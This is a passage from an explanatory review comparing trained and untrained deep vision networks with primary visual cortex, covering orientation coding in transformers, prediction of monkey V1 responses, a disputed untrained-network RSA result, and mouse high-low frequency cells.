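Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the feature, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the unit's activation removes. Suppose a patch has one of four equally likely orientations, so $H(X)$ is 2 bits. A unit that only distinguishes vertical from the other three removes 0.81 bits, so it scores 0.41.

The researchers compared the results with earlier recordings from V1 and higher visual areas in rats.

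| Feature | Trained VGG-16 | Rat cortex, from V1 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Falls with depth | Information falls |
| Contrast | Peaks in the third layer, then falls | Information falls |
| Orientation | Peaks in the fifth layer, then falls | Fewer cells are tuned to it |
| Corners | Peaks in the fifth layer, then falls more slowly | More cells are tuned to two orientations |

Training removes most luminance information in the first layer. A trained filter's weights sum to nearly zero, while those of the Prewitt edge filter sum to exactly zero. Random weights in such a small filter often don't sum to nearly zero, so untrained units respond to brightness.

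Training also causes the later fall in contrast information. When Muratore and colleagues kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and randomized the rest, contrast information continued to rise through the remaining convolutional layers. In the fully trained network it fell, so the fall can't simply be due to larger receptive fields.

The rat data show no initial rise in contrast or orientation, perhaps because they include no recordings from the stages before V1. The comparison is weakest for corners, where information falls after VGG-16's fifth layer while the share of corner-tuned cells in rats keeps growing. Information per unit and the number of tuned cells are different quantities, so the two trends needn't agree. The information measure also covers only single units, not the whole layer.

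### Orientation in vision transformers

In the IRIS study, Mohan and colleagues tested whether vision transformers develop a V1-like code for orientation. They presented the gratings described earlier and recorded activations at nine depths, from the first layer to the last. At each depth, they measured how well the activations preserved the spacing between angles, what share of units were selective for orientation, and how sharply those units were tuned.

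To measure sharpness, they fitted a smooth bump to each selective unit's tuning curve. If $\kappa$ describes how narrow the bump is, the response falls to half its height at this distance from the preferred angle:

$$\text{half-width} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 2$, the half-width is about 25 degrees. Most of the models had typical half-widths between 15 and 40 degrees, the range that Mohan and colleagues consider V1-like.

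In most models, the orientation code became stronger over the first layers and then weakened. The timing depended on how the model was trained.

| Model | Trained to | Orientation code with depth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Match images with captions | Rises, then falls |
| DeiT III | Predict labels | Rises, then falls |
| DINOv2 | Match views of an image, without labels | Stays strong until about 60% of the way through |
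| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of images | Still rising at the last layer |
| AIMv2 | Predict the next piece of a sequence | Collapses about 10% of the way through |

The masked autoencoder (MAE) may be the exception because filling in missing parts requires exact local detail through to the end of the network. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, had more selective units, but they were less sharply tuned.

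Model size mattered little. Small and large versions of the same model had almost identical curves when the researchers lined them up by relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, whose larger versions have wider layers but not more layers.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than data or architecture. That is plausible, but the models also learned from different images. The researchers checked the effect of the data only among models trained on captions, and every model was a transformer.

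They also followed one large OpenCLIP model through training. Its early layers became selective for orientation soon after training began. Early and middle layers ended up with more selective units than an untrained copy, while deep layers gradually lost theirs. These changes were less uniform than those in animals, where some V1 cells are already selective when the eyes first open and experience then sharpens their tuning.

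The deep layers still contain orientation information, even though their code for it is weaker. Linear probes could decode orientation throughout the models, although the deep layers no longer kept similar angles close together.

Convolutional networks resemble V1 partly because they are built with small receptive fields. Transformers develop an orientation code without that restriction, so small receptive fields can't be the whole explanation. This makes the images and the training task more likely causes, as they were for the uneven sensitivity to horizontal and vertical edges. But transformers still have some built-in locality, because they apply the same filters to every patch, and most patches in these models are only 14 or 16 pixels wide.

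### Predicting the responses of V1 cells

A stricter test is whether a layer can predict how cells respond to images that the researchers held back. Cadena and colleagues showed two monkeys 1,450 greyscale photographs, along with textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. They passed the same images through VGG-19 and predicted each cell's firing rate $r$ from one layer's activations $\Phi(x)$:

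$$r(x) = \exp\!\big(w^\top \Phi(x) + b\big)$$

The network stayed frozen, and only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ could vary between cells. The score is the share of image-dependent variation that the model explains, so it excludes random variation between repeats of the same image.

| Model | Share explained |
|---|---|
| One filter per cell | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| Bank of Gabor filters, including models of complex cells | 45.6% |
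| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% |

The first layer looks most like V1 but predicted V1 much worse than the fifth layer did. This may have been partly because first-layer receptive fields were too small, so the researchers repeated the test with the images enlarged and shrunk, which changes how much of the picture each unit covers. The best layer shifted somewhat, but the fifth layer at the original size still gave the highest score.

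Cadena and colleagues conclude that V1 does more than a bank of Gabor filters can. The evidence supports this, but VGG-19 explained only 6 percentage points more of the variation than the Gabor bank did, and left almost half unexplained. The comparison also didn't include VGG-19 with random weights, so we can't tell from it how much of the network's success came from training.

### An untrained network that seemed to beat a trained one

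In 2026, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* reported that a network with random weights matched human V1 better than a trained one. The networks had three convolutional layers, and training used 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The brain data came from fMRI scans of three people looking at 720 pictures of objects. The study used representational similarity analysis to compare the first layer's activity, averaged over the whole image, with activity in each person's V1.

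The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022, a difference of 0.031. After controlling for the pictures' pixel similarity, the difference was 0.034. All the scores were low, partly because the scans were noisy. One person's V1 data had a correlation of only about 0.051 with the average of the other two.

The trained network was also a poor example of a network with V1-like filters, because its first layer had colour patches and no clear Gabor filters. On a measure of how striped the filters were, it scored 1.99 and the untrained network scored 1.73, a small difference compared with the variation between filters. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether Gabor filters improve the match.

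Later analyses weakened the result further. The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide but tested on pictures at 224 pixels. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), the difference was −0.001 at 32 pixels and grew steadily with image size. Each picture's average brightness alone scored 0.054, about the same as the untrained network.

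*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) then traced the advantage to how the original study processed the scans. Some voxels respond more strongly than others whatever the picture, and this shared pattern can hide the differences between pictures. Suppose two pictures produce the opposite patterns (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) in three voxels, which have a correlation of −1. Adding the shared pattern (3, 0, −3) to both gives (4, −2, −2) and (2, 2, −4), which have a correlation of 0.5.

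Researchers can remove the shared pattern by subtracting each voxel's average within a scanning session. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's under different ways of normalising the voxel responses. The second dataset, the Natural Scenes Dataset, comes from eight people who viewed 515 photographs.

| Normalisation | Original 720 pictures | Natural Scenes Dataset |
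|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Across all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The original study normalised across all sessions, but its 720 pictures came from a single session for each person, so that session's shared pattern remained in the data. Leutenegger predicted in advance that leaving the shared pattern in the second dataset would create the same advantage, and it did in all eight people.

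The trained network also did better when a linear model predicted each voxel's response from the first layer's activations. This method fits a separate constant for each voxel, so the shared pattern can't affect the score. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, six larger networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, all matched V1 better than untrained copies.

With a different measure of distance, the untrained network's first layer still matched V1 better than the trained network's on the original 720 pictures, regardless of how the scans were normalised, but not on the second dataset. Leutenegger can't explain this discrepancy. Overall, though, the evidence no longer supports the claim that training makes the first layer less like V1.

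### What a match score can establish

A high score alone does not show that a network has learned what V1 computes. A linear model predicted voxel responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset with a correlation of 0.395 when it used the trained network's features and 0.342 when it used the untrained network's. A simple model that recorded only brightness and local contrast across the image reached 0.417. That simple model has no orientation filters, so a network could score well on this test without edge detectors.

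The type of recording probably matters too. Gabor filters did well in the monkey experiment, which recorded single cells, but poorly on the 720-picture scans. Each voxel in a scan combines signals from many cells with different preferred angles, so much of their orientation tuning may cancel out.

Choosing the layer with the highest score can mislead. In the original untrained network, the best match to V1 was a fully connected layer after all three convolutional layers. It scored 0.102, almost twice as high as the first layer, although a layer this late is an unlikely counterpart to V1.

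A match between a network layer and the early visual cortex is better evidence of learning if it disappears when the weights are random, as it did for AlexNet's texture preference and VGG-16's depth profiles. It is better evidence of V1-like computation if the network also outperforms simple models of brightness and contrast.

### High-low frequency cells in mice

Networks can also suggest what to look for in the brain. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors had no known counterpart in animals when researchers found them. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found similar cells in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). Their search didn't assume what the cells would prefer, so the similarity is more convincing than if they had set out to confirm the network result.

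On the first day, researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs and recorded the responses of thousands of V1 cells. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses and used it to generate 20 images per cell. The images had to differ as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of its maximum. On the second day, they showed the mice these images, and the same cells responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image.

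Many cells had a receptive field with two parts. One part responded to a texture even when the texture shifted, while the other responded only to a particular pattern in a fixed place. The texture part was tuned to higher spatial frequencies. The photographs that excited these cells often had an object boundary between the two parts.

The mouse cells clearly resemble high-low frequency detectors, but the match is incomplete. InceptionV1's units respond to a range of coarse patterns on one side, whereas the mouse cells need a specific one. The images were also generated with a convolutional network, which might favour patterns that such networks represent easily. The second day's recordings reduce this concern because they show that the images do excite the cells.

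This property would have been slow to find using photographs alone, because only 0.006% of more than 41 million photograph patches were predicted to evoke a response as strong as that evoked by the generated images.

### Similar responses, different mechanisms

A network unit and a cortical cell can respond similarly but compute their responses differently. A standard model of a complex cell squares the responses of two Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart in phase and adds the results, so the total is the same at every phase. The idealised complex Gabor unit described earlier adds four ReLU outputs instead, so its total varies somewhat with phase. Noisy recordings might not be enough to distinguish the two.

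Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, object more generally that prediction scores don't show what makes a network brain-like, because photographs mix simple and complex features and the fitting procedure can affect the result. They instead tested 32 networks for 15 properties of human or monkey vision, such as greater sensitivity to global shape than to local shape. A negative score meant that the network showed the opposite of the brain's behaviour.

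No network had all 15 properties. Convolutional networks often followed Weber's law, by which the perceived difference between two sizes depends on their ratio, but none of the transformers trained on ImageNet objects did. Most of these tests concern later stages of vision than V1, but they show that an overall score can hide specific differences.

Cadena and colleagues accept that a cell's responses may not be enough to identify the circuit that produced them. They suggest that an explanation may instead need to identify the goal that shaped the system. If the activations of a network trained to recognise objects predict V1 responses, that is evidence that V1's features suit object recognition, even if the brain computes them differently. The evidence is weaker when networks trained for other goals, or networks with random weights, predict V1 responses almost as well.

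Comparing mechanisms requires evidence about wiring as well as responses. Ding and colleagues also analysed a map of the connections between cells in mouse V1, and found that cells tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the cells that sent them signals. InceptionV1's complex Gabor units also tend to tolerate more variation than the units that feed into them.
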